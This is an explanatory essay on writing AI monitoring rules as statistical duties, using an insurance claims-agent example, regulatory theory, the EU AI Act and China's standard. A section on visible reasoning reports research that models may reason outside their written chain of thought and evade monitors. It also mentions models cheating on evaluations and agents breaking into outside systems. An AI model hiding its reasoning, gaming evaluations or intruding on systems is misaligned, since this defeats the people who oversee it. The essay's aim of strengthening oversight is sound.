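# Writing AI Monitoring Rules as Statistical Duties Rather Than Required Techniques

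## What a monitoring rule has to specify

An AI monitoring rule is a legal duty to watch an AI system while it is in use and to act on the findings. Such rules supplement testing before release, because controlled tests cannot reproduce everything the system will encounter from users, attackers and changing circumstances. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input, so passing a test does not guarantee that the next answer will be acceptable. Drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, the report also concludes that the field lacks settled methods and a common vocabulary. Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to define its terms first, and an ordinary insurance claim can illustrate most of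 them.

### From event to alarm

Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an AI system that the German insurer runs in Australia for spoiled-food claims. After a storm cuts the power and the food in a refrigerator spoils, the customer files an online claim for less than 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents, each a program with one task, then process the claim. A planner starts the process, and a cyber agent handles data security. Three others check that the policy covers spoiled food, that a storm hit the area, and that nothing points to fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent summarises all these decisions for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches the handler within five minutes.

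Some systems complete some cases without a person. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, and that staff receive the cases the system is uncertain about.

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent settle small claims alone and sets a monitor over it. A monitor is any person, program or combination of the two that watches an AI system in use and raises alarms. Runtime monitoring means checking the system's inputs, outputs or actions during use. In this example, the event is the agent's proposal to refuse a claim because it found no storm in the weather record. The monitor processes the file and gives the proposal a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be wrong. The score is 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.80 that the insurer chose in advance, so the monitor holds back the refusal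 and raises an alarm. A claims handler opens the file, finds that the local weather station had lost power, and pays the claim. If the score had been 0.70, the refusal would have gone out without a claims handler reviewing it.

The handler's role is easy to leave out of a rule. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that organisations often have no clear plan for responding when a monitor detects an anomaly.

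### The monitor's two errors

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in a month and claims handlers later decide every case afresh, so that the insurer knows which decisions were wrong. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Decision was wrong | Decision was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 150 | 490 | 640 |
| Monitor raised no alarm | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
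| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful events that the monitor fails to flag, which here is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, which here is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%.

Neither rate uses all 10,000 decisions as its denominator. A drafter who overlooks this could write a rule requiring "95% accuracy", which the monitor in the table would fail because it gives the right verdict on 9,460 decisions, or 94.6%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would pass, because wrong decisions are rare and it would be right about 98% of the time. The false-alarm rate is also easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In this example, the false-alarm rate is only 5%, but handlers open 640 files and find nothing wrong in 490 of them, about 77%.

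Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the insurer lowers it from 0.80 to 0.60, misses might fall from 50 to 20 (a miss rate of 10%) while false alarms rise from 490 to 1,470 (a false-alarm rate of 15%). Handlers would then have 1,650 files to open instead of 640. A monitor could satisfy a limit on the miss rate alone by flagging every file.

### Why the rates are uncertain and do not stay put

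Few insurers will decide 10,000 cases twice. Usually nobody reviews the cases where the monitor raises no alarm, and those include the misses. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because they often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. So the insurer checks a sample of cases and estimates from it.

If the reviewers' sample contains 20 wrong decisions and the monitor missed five of them, the observed miss rate is again 25%, but the true rate could be much higher because the sample is so small. An upper 95% confidence bound is a limit calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would put the limit at or above the true rate 95% of the time. For five misses in 20, that bound is about 46%. For 50 misses in 200, it is just over 30%, so the insurer with the larger sample can support a much stronger claim even though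 the observed rate is the same. A NIST draft on testing before release takes a similar approach. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and stop treating benchmark scores as absolute.

Calibration means checking a monitor against cases with known answers and correcting it so that its stated scores or error rates are accurate. Among decisions that the monitor scores at about 0.80, roughly eight in ten should prove wrong. If only four in ten do, the score overstates the risk of error, and the insurer has to adjust either the scores or the threshold it applies to them. This requires comparing the system's outputs with what turned out to be right. Allianz has something close to this for its Australian claims, where management dashboards show AI outputs beside actual claim outcomes.

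Calibration does not last, because of drift. Drift here means a change over time in the system, its users or its inputs that makes earlier measurements unreliable. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines drift more narrowly as the decay of a model's performance as the data it receives in use depart from its training data. The wider definition is more useful for a monitoring rule. An insurer may measure its miss rate in March and find in November that customers are sending in computer-generated receipts of a kind the monitor was not built to recognise. Or a supplier may have updated the agent's underlying model while the insurer changed nothing.

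The miss rate can also rise because a firm fixes the faults its monitor finds. One participant in the NIST workshops asked what happens to the monitoring of drift when a firm acts quickly on its findings, and the figures in the table can be used to show one effect. If the insurer repairs the faults behind 100 of the 150 wrong decisions that the monitor caught, the next month's count may be 50 caught and 50 missed. The miss rate has then doubled to 50%, although no more wrong decisions reach customers than before. A drafter who limits the miss rate may therefore want the number of uncaught errors reported beside it.

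### One duty in three forms

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity. A regulator concerned that the claims agent wrongly refuses claims could write three quite different rules, one for each stage.

| Form of rule | Stage | The duty in one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Acting | The insurer shall run a second AI model, from a different supplier, over every refusal the claims agent proposes. |
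| Performance-based | Output | The insurer shall show each quarter, with 95% confidence, that its monitor misses no more than 10% of wrongful refusals. |
| Management-based | Planning | The insurer shall write, follow and yearly review a plan for finding and correcting wrongful refusals, and shall document what it did. |

A prescriptive rule names the technique or equipment that a firm must use. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of rule "technology-based", and others call it a design standard. A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan, document and review its own controls. The performance-based sentence in the table is also a statistical duty, meaning that the result it requires is a rate or an error, stated with a confidence level.

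Performance-based rules vary widely in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives the example of plants beside a railway. A loose rule requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. "The insurer shall reliably detect wrongful refusals" is the loose version of the duty above. A drafter can tighten it by specifying the three parts that *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) takes from earlier work by Hemenway: a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. Here the requirement is that the monitor catch wrongful refusals, and the criterion is 10% at 95% confidence. The sentence in the table doesn't yet specify a test, so two honest firms could report figures that aren't comparable.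 One possible test is to have experienced handlers decide a random sample of refusals afresh, without knowing the agent's or the monitor's results.

A management-based rule can also contain numbers, but the firm picks them. Under the US food safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied, a meat processor identifies the points in its production where it can control a hazard, sets its own limit for each, and writes down how it will check the limit and what it will do after a breach. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, describes a plan that covers the system's uses and goals and its possible failures and harms. Regulators could inspect the documents, and outside auditors might review them.

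The forms overlap. Montgomery and colleagues quote a US court's remark that a rule requiring drivers to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring headlights. Similarly, an error limit that only one product on the market can meet would have much the same effect as a rule naming that product.

The literature also labels these rules inconsistently. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) groups performance-based and management-based rules under "principle-based" regulation, the flexible alternative to specific rules. Coglianese and Crum count mandatory performance levels and required techniques as rigid "guardrails", and contrast both with management-based rules. A statistical duty therefore counts as flexible in the first scheme and rigid in the second, so anyone arguing for or against "flexible regulation" has to specify which sense they mean before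 the argument can help decide what form a rule should take.

### Where the detail sits

A duty is usually spread across several layers of text, as in Wisconsin's insurance rules. At the top are statutes, one of which forbids premium rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whatever method produced them. Below them, the state's administrative code sets standards for investigating and settling claims. The next layer is official guidance, a March 2025 bulletin in which the state's insurance regulator describes the written AI programme it expects of each insurer and the documents its examiners may request. Insurers may base the programme on an outside standard, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The insurer's programme is the lowest layer.

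The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin of this type in December 2023. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (InsuranceNewsNet). About half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026 (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*).

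Wisconsin's bulletin contains no error limit. It lists documents that examiners may request, including the "measurements, standards, or thresholds" that the insurer has adopted. Any numerical limit would be in the insurer's plan.

Details are easier to change when they are in lower-level documents, because fewer people have to agree. A statute needs a vote of the legislature and an administrative rule needs the agency's formal procedure, whereas a commissioner can reissue a bulletin and an insurer can rewrite its plan quickly. Lower-level documents are not always faster to change, however. Schuett and colleagues observe that legislation usually takes longest to update, but that technical standards can also be slow when many parties must reach consensus, and that regulators' speed varies by country.

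The duty on wrongful refusals could be divided among the layers. The statute would require insurers to detect such refusals and empower the regulator to set a limit. A regulation would fix the limit at 10% with 95% confidence. A standard would describe how to draw and judge the sample, guidance would list the records that examiners will want, and the plan would name the monitor and its threshold of 0.80. When a better monitor becomes available, only the plan would have to change. If 10% proves too lax, the regulator would amend the regulation without changing the statute.

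Leaving detail to lower levels of rule-making also shifts power, often towards the regulated firms. Schuett and colleagues advise lawmakers to ask who has the expertise to fill in the detail, whether that body's incentives match the aim of the law, and whether anyone above it can oversee the work or take it back. A regulator can keep some control by reserving the power to decide whether following a given standard counts as complying with the law, a power that matters under the EU AI Act.

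### What the drafter has to settle

Rao and colleagues sorted the open questions from their workshops under why, who, what, when and how. For someone writing a legal duty, these reduce to five questions.

1. What does the firm measure? The drafter has to define both the event and the harm. Wisconsin's term "Adverse Consumer Outcome" covers decisions that hurt a consumer in breach of insurance standards. A fraudulent claim that the agent pays by mistake falls outside it, though the insurer may care about little else. The two definitions would fill the table of counts with different numbers.

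2. How well must the monitor do? An answer needs a limit for each error, a confidence level and a period over which to count. It also needs a trigger: participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", set against an agreed baseline, that start a review or a correction.

3. With what records? A claim that passes through seven agents can leave traces in several places, and Rao and colleagues report that scattered logs are a common obstacle. An audit agent's summary may be enough for the handler who decides on a payment. Someone who wants to recompute a miss rate needs the score, the threshold in force at the time, the alarm if there was one, and the answer that later proved right.

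4. Kept how long? Some errors surface only when a customer appeals months afterwards, which argues for long storage, while claim files hold private information, which argues for short. The Wisconsin Office names record retention as something an insurer's programme should address and gives no period.

5. Checked by whom? The insurer can check itself, hire an auditor or submit to the regulator. If a supplier built the agent, the insurer may need a contract that gives it audit rights, which the Wisconsin bulletin suggests where such terms are appropriate and available. State regulators have begun to build their own capacity: NAIC (2026) records that a pilot of an evaluation tool for insurers' AI systems started in March 2026, with the participating states using it in examinations of market conduct and of finances.

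## Choosing between a required technique, a required result and a required process

The choice among the three forms of the duty on wrongful refusals depends on what the regulator and firms know and what can be verified. A prescriptive rule works only if the regulator knows which technique is effective. A performance-based rule needs a result that someone outside the firm can verify. A management-based rule makes sense when firms understand their own risks better than the regulator does and the regulator can inspect how they manage them.

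### The conditions for each form

Much of the thinking on these conditions goes back to a 2002 workshop in Washington, where officials from a dozen US agencies met academic researchers. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary of the discussion, a design standard might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology has a good record. Inspectors can enforce it with a checklist, and some small firms would rather have exact instructions than pay to find their own solution.

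A prescriptive rule works badly when the technology changes or when firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all. Montgomery and colleagues add that it can keep an outdated remedy in use and guarantee a market to whoever sells it. The rule that insurers must run a second AI model over every refusal could do both. It also wouldn't specify how many wrongful refusals the second model must catch. Several workshop participants noted that prescriptive standards can be a "fig leaf" because nobody may have examined the level of performance they deliver.

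Performance-based rules work well where a regulator can observe the result directly, as with a gauge that continuously measures what leaves a smokestack. They are much harder to apply to nuclear accidents and large fires, which are too rare to count, so firms have to predict their performance with models. These models depend on assumptions, for example about how people react to a fire alarm. A workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms read their own models too favourably.

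Measurement can also become a burden. The US Environmental Protection Agency let engine makers choose how to cut nitrogen oxide emissions, but over the years it added so many testing requirements that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to follow them. Montgomery and colleagues take this example from Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), which urges decision makers to look closely at how they will enforce each alternative. A statistical duty on monitors carries the same risk, because a test protocol that specifies every detail of sampling, scoring and software may leave firms little real choice of monitor.

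According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based rules suit varied firms whose outputs are hard to observe. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which seldom reveals microbes. In 1992, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 had killed more than 2,000 people, the US adopted a chemical safety rule. It covered drug makers, oil firms and public wastewater plants, which were too varied for a single list of required equipment.

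The food rules also show how much inspection a management-based rule needs. A meat processor does not need advance approval for its plan, but officials may read the plan and all related records, take their own samples, and find the firm in violation if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the plant. Without powers like these, a regulator would have little evidence beyond the firm's own claim that it follows its plan.

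Some advocates of these forms are more confident than the evidence comparing them warrants. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules took effect. Neither result shows whether a numerical limit would have done better. When Coglianese and Nash searched the literature in the early 2000s and asked colleagues around the world, they found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other approaches.

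Regulators can also combine forms. US rules for passenger trains require a design in which parts of the car absorb the force of a crash, and they also set how much force those parts must absorb in tests. Another combination is the equivalency clause, which names a technique but accepts any other that achieves a comparable result. For the insurer, the clause might require a second AI model "or another monitor shown to miss no more wrongful refusals". An equivalency clause needs much of the same measurement as a performance-based rule, because somebody first has to measure how many wrongful refusals the second model misses.

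### The argument that only process rules suit AI

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this reasoning to foundation models, AI models trained broadly enough to serve many purposes. It compares such a model to a Swiss army knife and argues largely by elimination.

Prescriptive rules are the first option to eliminate. AI systems differ in design, training and use, and the possible harms vary with the use. A regulator would need to foresee all this in enough detail to tell developers what to build. Even developers are often surprised by what their models can do, and small changes in the training data can alter a model's behaviour.

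Performance standards are only somewhat better. Coglianese and Crum object that such standards cover only problems the regulator has identified in advance. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which seems harmless, and later let the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard for accurate orders would not cover the new danger. Coglianese and Crum also argue that regulators need some way to test or monitor compliance, which may be exceedingly difficult even for a problem everyone has foreseen. They conclude that these limits may make performance standards as infeasible as prescriptive rules in many if not most cases.

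That leaves management-based regulation as the main preventive strategy, alongside disclosure and liability after harm occurs. The argument for leaving the planning to firms is that a developer usually knows more than a regulator about how people use its product and what goes wrong. But firms also need an incentive to act on what they know, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, because a firm that knows about a problem may still prefer not to fix it.

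They leave more room for the other forms than their conclusion might suggest. They write that performance standards might well apply where a foundation model does one narrow job, such as checking legal citations. In *Leashes, not guardrails* they also accept performance tests for AI-assisted brakes, and even a prescriptive rule requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

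Performance disclosure obliges a firm to publish evidence of its results without requiring any particular level. For example, an insurer could have to report its miss rate and confidence bound every quarter while the law set no limit. Disclosure still requires an agreed measure. It would be a sensible first stage for a regulator that doesn't yet know whether a 10% limit on the miss rate would be strict, lax or unattainable.

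### Measuring the monitor instead of the AI system

The objections to performance standards concern the AI system's performance, so they are somewhat weaker when the rule sets a standard for the monitor instead. The claims agent may run on a model that can also write software or plan a holiday, but its monitor only has to flag wrongful refusals. This task is close to the narrow, well-defined function for which Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards. The regulator has to define the event whose miss rate it wants to limit, but it does not have to foresee everything the agent might do.

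Testing compliance also becomes more practical, because people can run a monitor on cases with known answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models during AISI's evaluations. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still treated its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds.

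That caution is warranted because a hand-made set contains only the cheating that somebody noticed. If people and the monitor overlook the same kind of cheating, the estimated miss rate will be too low. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases helps if the reviewers can recognise the harm. An experienced claims handler can usually tell whether a refusal was wrong, but a reviewer may find it much harder to tell whether a long program contains a deliberate weakness.

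The objection about foreseeing problems still applies when the monitor's task is open-ended. If a firm gives an agent access to its email, bank account and customer records, and the law requires a monitor to catch "harmful actions", the regulator again has to list everything that could go wrong. A monitor might catch 98% of the events on that list while missing every harmful action the regulator didn't foresee.

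Very rare events are also a problem. Even a monitor that misses nothing must be tested on 29 known harmful events before its owner can claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 10%. If one decision in 50 is wrong, as in the insurance example, reviewers would find 29 wrong decisions in about 1,450. If one action in a million is harmful, they would have to review about 29 million. The firm would have to rely instead on seeded tests, which place cases with known answers in the monitored stream. It would then have to predict performance from artificial conditions, a difficulty the Washington workshop identified with nuclear accidents.

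Another reason not to rely on the miss rate alone is that, as Coglianese and Nash point out, performance standards differ in how far their targets lie from the regulation's ultimate objective. Here the objective is that customers receive what their policies promise, and the miss rate is several steps away from it. Even if the miss rate stays constant, handlers may dismiss correct alarms, or the agent may make more errors, so that more of them go undetected.

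The objection to performance standards is therefore weak for monitors of frequent events that people can check, but still strong for open-ended or very rare harms. Since many AI agents can cause both kinds of event, a drafter could split the duty. A statistical limit would apply to events the firm can count. A management-based duty would require the firm to look for new kinds of harm and bring each one under the limit once the firm can define and count it.

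### Licensed private regulators

A regulator may agree with all of this and still lack the staff to do the measuring. For such cases, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that the government set the required outcome and license private regulators that can demonstrate that their services achieve it. The outcome could be a number, such as how often a system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle. Firms would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business.

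For claims agents, a private regulator might connect to twenty insurers' systems and have its own claims handlers measure each insurer's miss rate. It could improve its methods without waiting for a new law. Hadfield and Clark expect much of the benefit to come from such tools. Their example is a private banking regulator that uses machine learning to sample and audit banks' transactions. They doubt that governments would build such technology. They also expect private regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each government.

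The proposal still needs a measurable outcome, because a government that cannot tell whether wrongful refusals are falling cannot tell a good private regulator from a bad one. It also creates a conflict of interest, since firms would choose and pay their own regulator, and a lenient one might attract more customers. Hadfield and Clark want government rules to protect the integrity of the market, and they accept that the model will not work in all circumstances. When they published the paper, Hadfield was affiliated with the AI developer OpenAI, and Clark worked for its competitor Anthropic. Their proposal would let companies like these choose their regulator, so a drafter may want to add a safeguard, such as having the government assign private regulators to firms.

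### Visible reasoning as a test case

Many AI models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought, or visible reasoning, and a monitor can read it. If the claims agent writes "no weather data for this postcode, so no storm" before refusing a claim, the monitor has a clue that the refusal letter would not contain. A drafter might therefore want to make chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory.

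Research since 2025 suggests why that would be risky. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described visible reasoning as a unique opportunity to detect an intent to misbehave. They recommended investing in monitoring it alongside other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since a monitor has more reason to rely on a model's reasoning if the model has little control over what that reasoning reveals.

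By November the outlook was worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, examined how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. It found that better basic training and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. The paper acknowledges that both properties are imperfect proxies, but together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

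AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might deteriorate, based partly on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

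Monitoring visible reasoning therefore fails the main condition for a prescriptive rule, which is that the technique be stable and have a good record. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that people understand their effectiveness and limits poorly. If a law required firms to monitor visible reasoning, a firm could comply by running the same monitor for years, even as it caught less and less. A statistical duty would expose the decline as a rising miss rate, as long as the firm kept testing on current models and realistic cases. The firm would then have to add other evidence, such as records of the agent's actions, or stop using the agent for that task.

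### Whether the law should protect visible reasoning

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If visible reasoning is valuable and under threat, perhaps the law should preserve it. A rule on results alone leaves a developer free to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, as long as some monitor meets the limit. The developer would benefit from the gain in speed or capability, but much of the loss would fall on others. A miss rate for wrongful refusals does not measure the value of written reasoning to investigators, who use it after an incident to reconstruct what happened, or to monitors, which can use it to find kinds of misbehaviour that no one has yet defined.

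O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take this side of the dispute in *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare. Writing after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, they argue that gains in capability must not reduce the ability to scrutinise AI. Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of visible reasoning.

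A drafter could turn these positions into law in several ways. The most prescriptive would require models to reason in readable language. A performance-based version would set a minimum share of test misbehaviour that a reference monitor must detect from the reasoning text. A management-based version would build on the request by Korbak and colleagues. It would require a developer to assess the effect, record its reasons and notify the regulator before changing a model's design or training in a way that might make its reasoning less informative.

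The findings of Wang and colleagues make the prescriptive version hard to defend. A model can produce readable text and still do the important part of its reasoning outside that text, so a requirement to show reasoning would not ensure that the shown reasoning is informative. Part of the decline also comes from improvements in basic training, which make models better at almost everything. A rule strong enough to stop it might have to restrict general progress in AI. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much larger decision than the choice of a monitoring technique, and a legislature should make it openly.

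A minimum level of detection would address the real concern more directly. But the available measures are proxies, and a developer could train a model to do well on the reference test. The management-based version avoids writing a doubtful number into law, though its effect depends on whether the regulator can object to the change or is only notified of it.

A statistical duty gives developers some reason to keep their models readable. If a developer gives up visible reasoning and its customers' monitors then miss more, those customers can't meet their limits and may buy another model. This incentive covers only events that customers measure. For other events, a duty to assess and notify seems the better protection for now. It slows a change that may be hard to reverse, and it doesn't assume that today's technique will keep working.

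### China's mixture of pass rates and named techniques

China's security standard for generative AI services is an example of a mixed rule. It first appeared in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 text, so they are worth checking against the newer one before reuse.

That text sets performance limits. A provider must test its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On two further samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The two refusal limits work together, like limits on misses and false alarms, because a model that refused everything would meet the first and fail the second. A precise limit can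 serve any definition of harm, and here "unacceptable" includes political content that the Chinese state prohibits.

The limits apply to the observed rates and don't allow for chance. A model that answers 15 of 300 forbidden questions passes with exactly 95%, but the upper 95% confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 7.6%. A provider could also repeat the test with new questions until it got a favourable sample, unless the assessor prevented this.

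The document sets error limits for the AI system but largely prescribes techniques for monitoring what users type. Providers must screen inputs with keyword lists, classification models or similar methods, and act against users who repeatedly enter prohibited content, for example by suspending their service. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, but this minimum doesn't measure how many prohibited inputs the list catches. A drafter elsewhere could reasonably set error limits for the monitor and prescribe techniques for the AI system, because the monitor's task is much easier to define.

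### Matching the rule to the problem

The table matches features of a monitoring problem to the form of rule that suits them. One system can fall under several rows. For the claims agent, wrongful refusals are common enough to be counted, so they call for a statistical duty. A new type of error that nobody has defined calls for a management-based duty.

| Feature of the problem | Form of rule | Main weakness to guard against |
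|---|---|---|
| A technique has a good record, the technology is stable and firms are similar | Prescriptive, with an equivalency clause | The technique becomes outdated while firms remain compliant |
| People can define the harmful event, it is frequent, and reviewers can check it afterwards | Performance-based: limits on misses and false alarms, with a confidence level | The test grows so detailed that it dictates the monitor |
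| The event is measurable, but nobody knows what limit is reasonable | Disclosure of error rates first, a limit later | Firms measure differently, so their figures are not comparable |
| The outcome is measurable, but the regulator lacks the staff to measure it | Performance-based, with licensed private regulators or auditors | Firms choose the most lenient overseer |
| People can define the event, but it is too rare to count | Management-based, with seeded tests | Artificial cases differ from real ones |
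| Harms are open-ended or differ greatly between firms | Management-based, with rights to inspect records and take samples | The plan exists only on paper |
| Developers may give up a design that helps oversight | Management-based: assess and notify before the change, then test the monitor again | The regulator receives the notice but cannot object |

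## What the EU AI Act's monitoring rules fix and what they leave open

The monitoring rules in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, are mostly management-based. Article 72, the main one, requires providers to plan, run and document the monitoring of their "high-risk" systems, but lets them choose the numbers. A provider places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring people's credit or selecting job applicants.

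The duty would probably not apply to an agent that settles spoiled-food claims, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The agent's figures are still convenient for testing the law. If the Act did treat the agent as high-risk and a software company sold it to European insurers, the software company would be the provider and each insurer would be a deployer.

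### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to establish and document a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and to the risks of the AI system. Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, so that it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

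That definition does not require runtime monitoring. The software company could let the agent send every refusal unchecked, review complaints and a sample of decided claims once a month, and still have a post-market monitoring system. The company could also argue that light checks are proportionate for claims of a few hundred euros, and a supervisor could reply that the agent decides 10,000 of them a month.

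Paragraph 2 requires the monitoring system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system continuously complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Waiting for complaints would probably not count as active monitoring, and stopping after a good first year would not cover the system's lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For a claim that passes through seven agents, that could mean checking whether an error by the weather agent changes what the payout agent does.

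The data may come from deployers or from other sources. This can make an error rate hard to calculate, because the insurer learns which refusals were wrong and the software company may not. Paragraph 2 doesn't itself oblige the insurer to share that information, so the company has to secure it by contract. Sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement deployers is exempt, so the provider of a police system may have to judge it without some of the cases that would reveal its mistakes.

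Paragraph 3 requires a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Paragraph 4 lets some providers avoid running two monitoring systems. If product safety law already requires a maker of medical devices to have a monitoring plan, the maker can add the AI Act's elements to that plan, as long as the result gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions whose high-risk systems fall under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring, have the same choice if EU financial law already regulates their internal governance.

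None of the four paragraphs sets an error rate, a sample size or a frequency. One provider might check 50 decisions a year and another 1,000 a month, and both could call their monitoring systematic.

### The accuracy that a provider declares

Article 15 comes closer to setting a numerical requirement. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used in the accompanying instructions. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the Article doesn't require any particular benchmark.

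Together with Article 72, this creates a kind of statistical duty that the provider sets for itself. Once the software company has declared that its agent is 98% accurate, its monitoring must be able to show whether that is still true. Suppose a later check of 1,000 random decisions finds 960 correct. The upper 95% confidence bound on the agent's accuracy is then about 97%, so the declared figure is hard to defend. If the company had checked only 50 decisions and found 48 correct, the observed accuracy would again be 96%, but the bound would be about 99%, so the check would not contradict the declared figure. Since the law sets no sample size, a company that wants to avoid finding a shortfall can choose the smaller check.

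The provider also chooses the metric. In the invented month used earlier, 200 of the agent's 10,000 decisions were wrong, which gives an accuracy of 98%. If the agent refused 800 claims and 120 of those refusals were wrong, then 15% of the refused claims were valid, but the declared accuracy would not show this. A supervisor could argue that overall accuracy is an inappropriate metric for a system whose main danger is wrongful refusal, but the argument would depend on the word "appropriate", which Article 15 does not quantify.

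The Article's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity also cause difficulty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both. The declaration concerns the AI system's own performance, so a provider that runs a monitor over the claims agent need not declare how many wrong decisions the monitor misses, unless the monitor is itself part of what the provider has to assess.

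### From a binding template to a voluntary one

Article 72(3) of the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of the plan's elements, by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, removed that requirement. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission must now issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

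Recital 41, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the official reasons for dropping the binding template. EU institutions should impose harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary, and providers gain flexibility to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. Providers still need clarity about what Article 72 requires, according to the recital, and the guidance and a "voluntary template" are meant to provide it.

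The change was part of a wider effort to make the Act easier to apply. Before proposing it, the European Commission held a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. According to Recital 2, stakeholders saw a need for measures to make compliance easier and clearer. Those two goals conflict here, because a firm with a mature monitoring system benefits from being free to keep it, while a small firm that has never written a monitoring plan may have preferred a form to fill in.

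A fair objection to the change is that it makes plans harder for supervisors to compare. If every provider of credit-scoring systems had to answer the same questions in the same order, an authority could compare twenty plans and see which one had no estimate of missed errors. With free-form plans, it has to find that information in each one. But the loss is smaller than it may look, because a template only fixes headings, and the original paragraph did not require the Commission to put an error limit under any of them.

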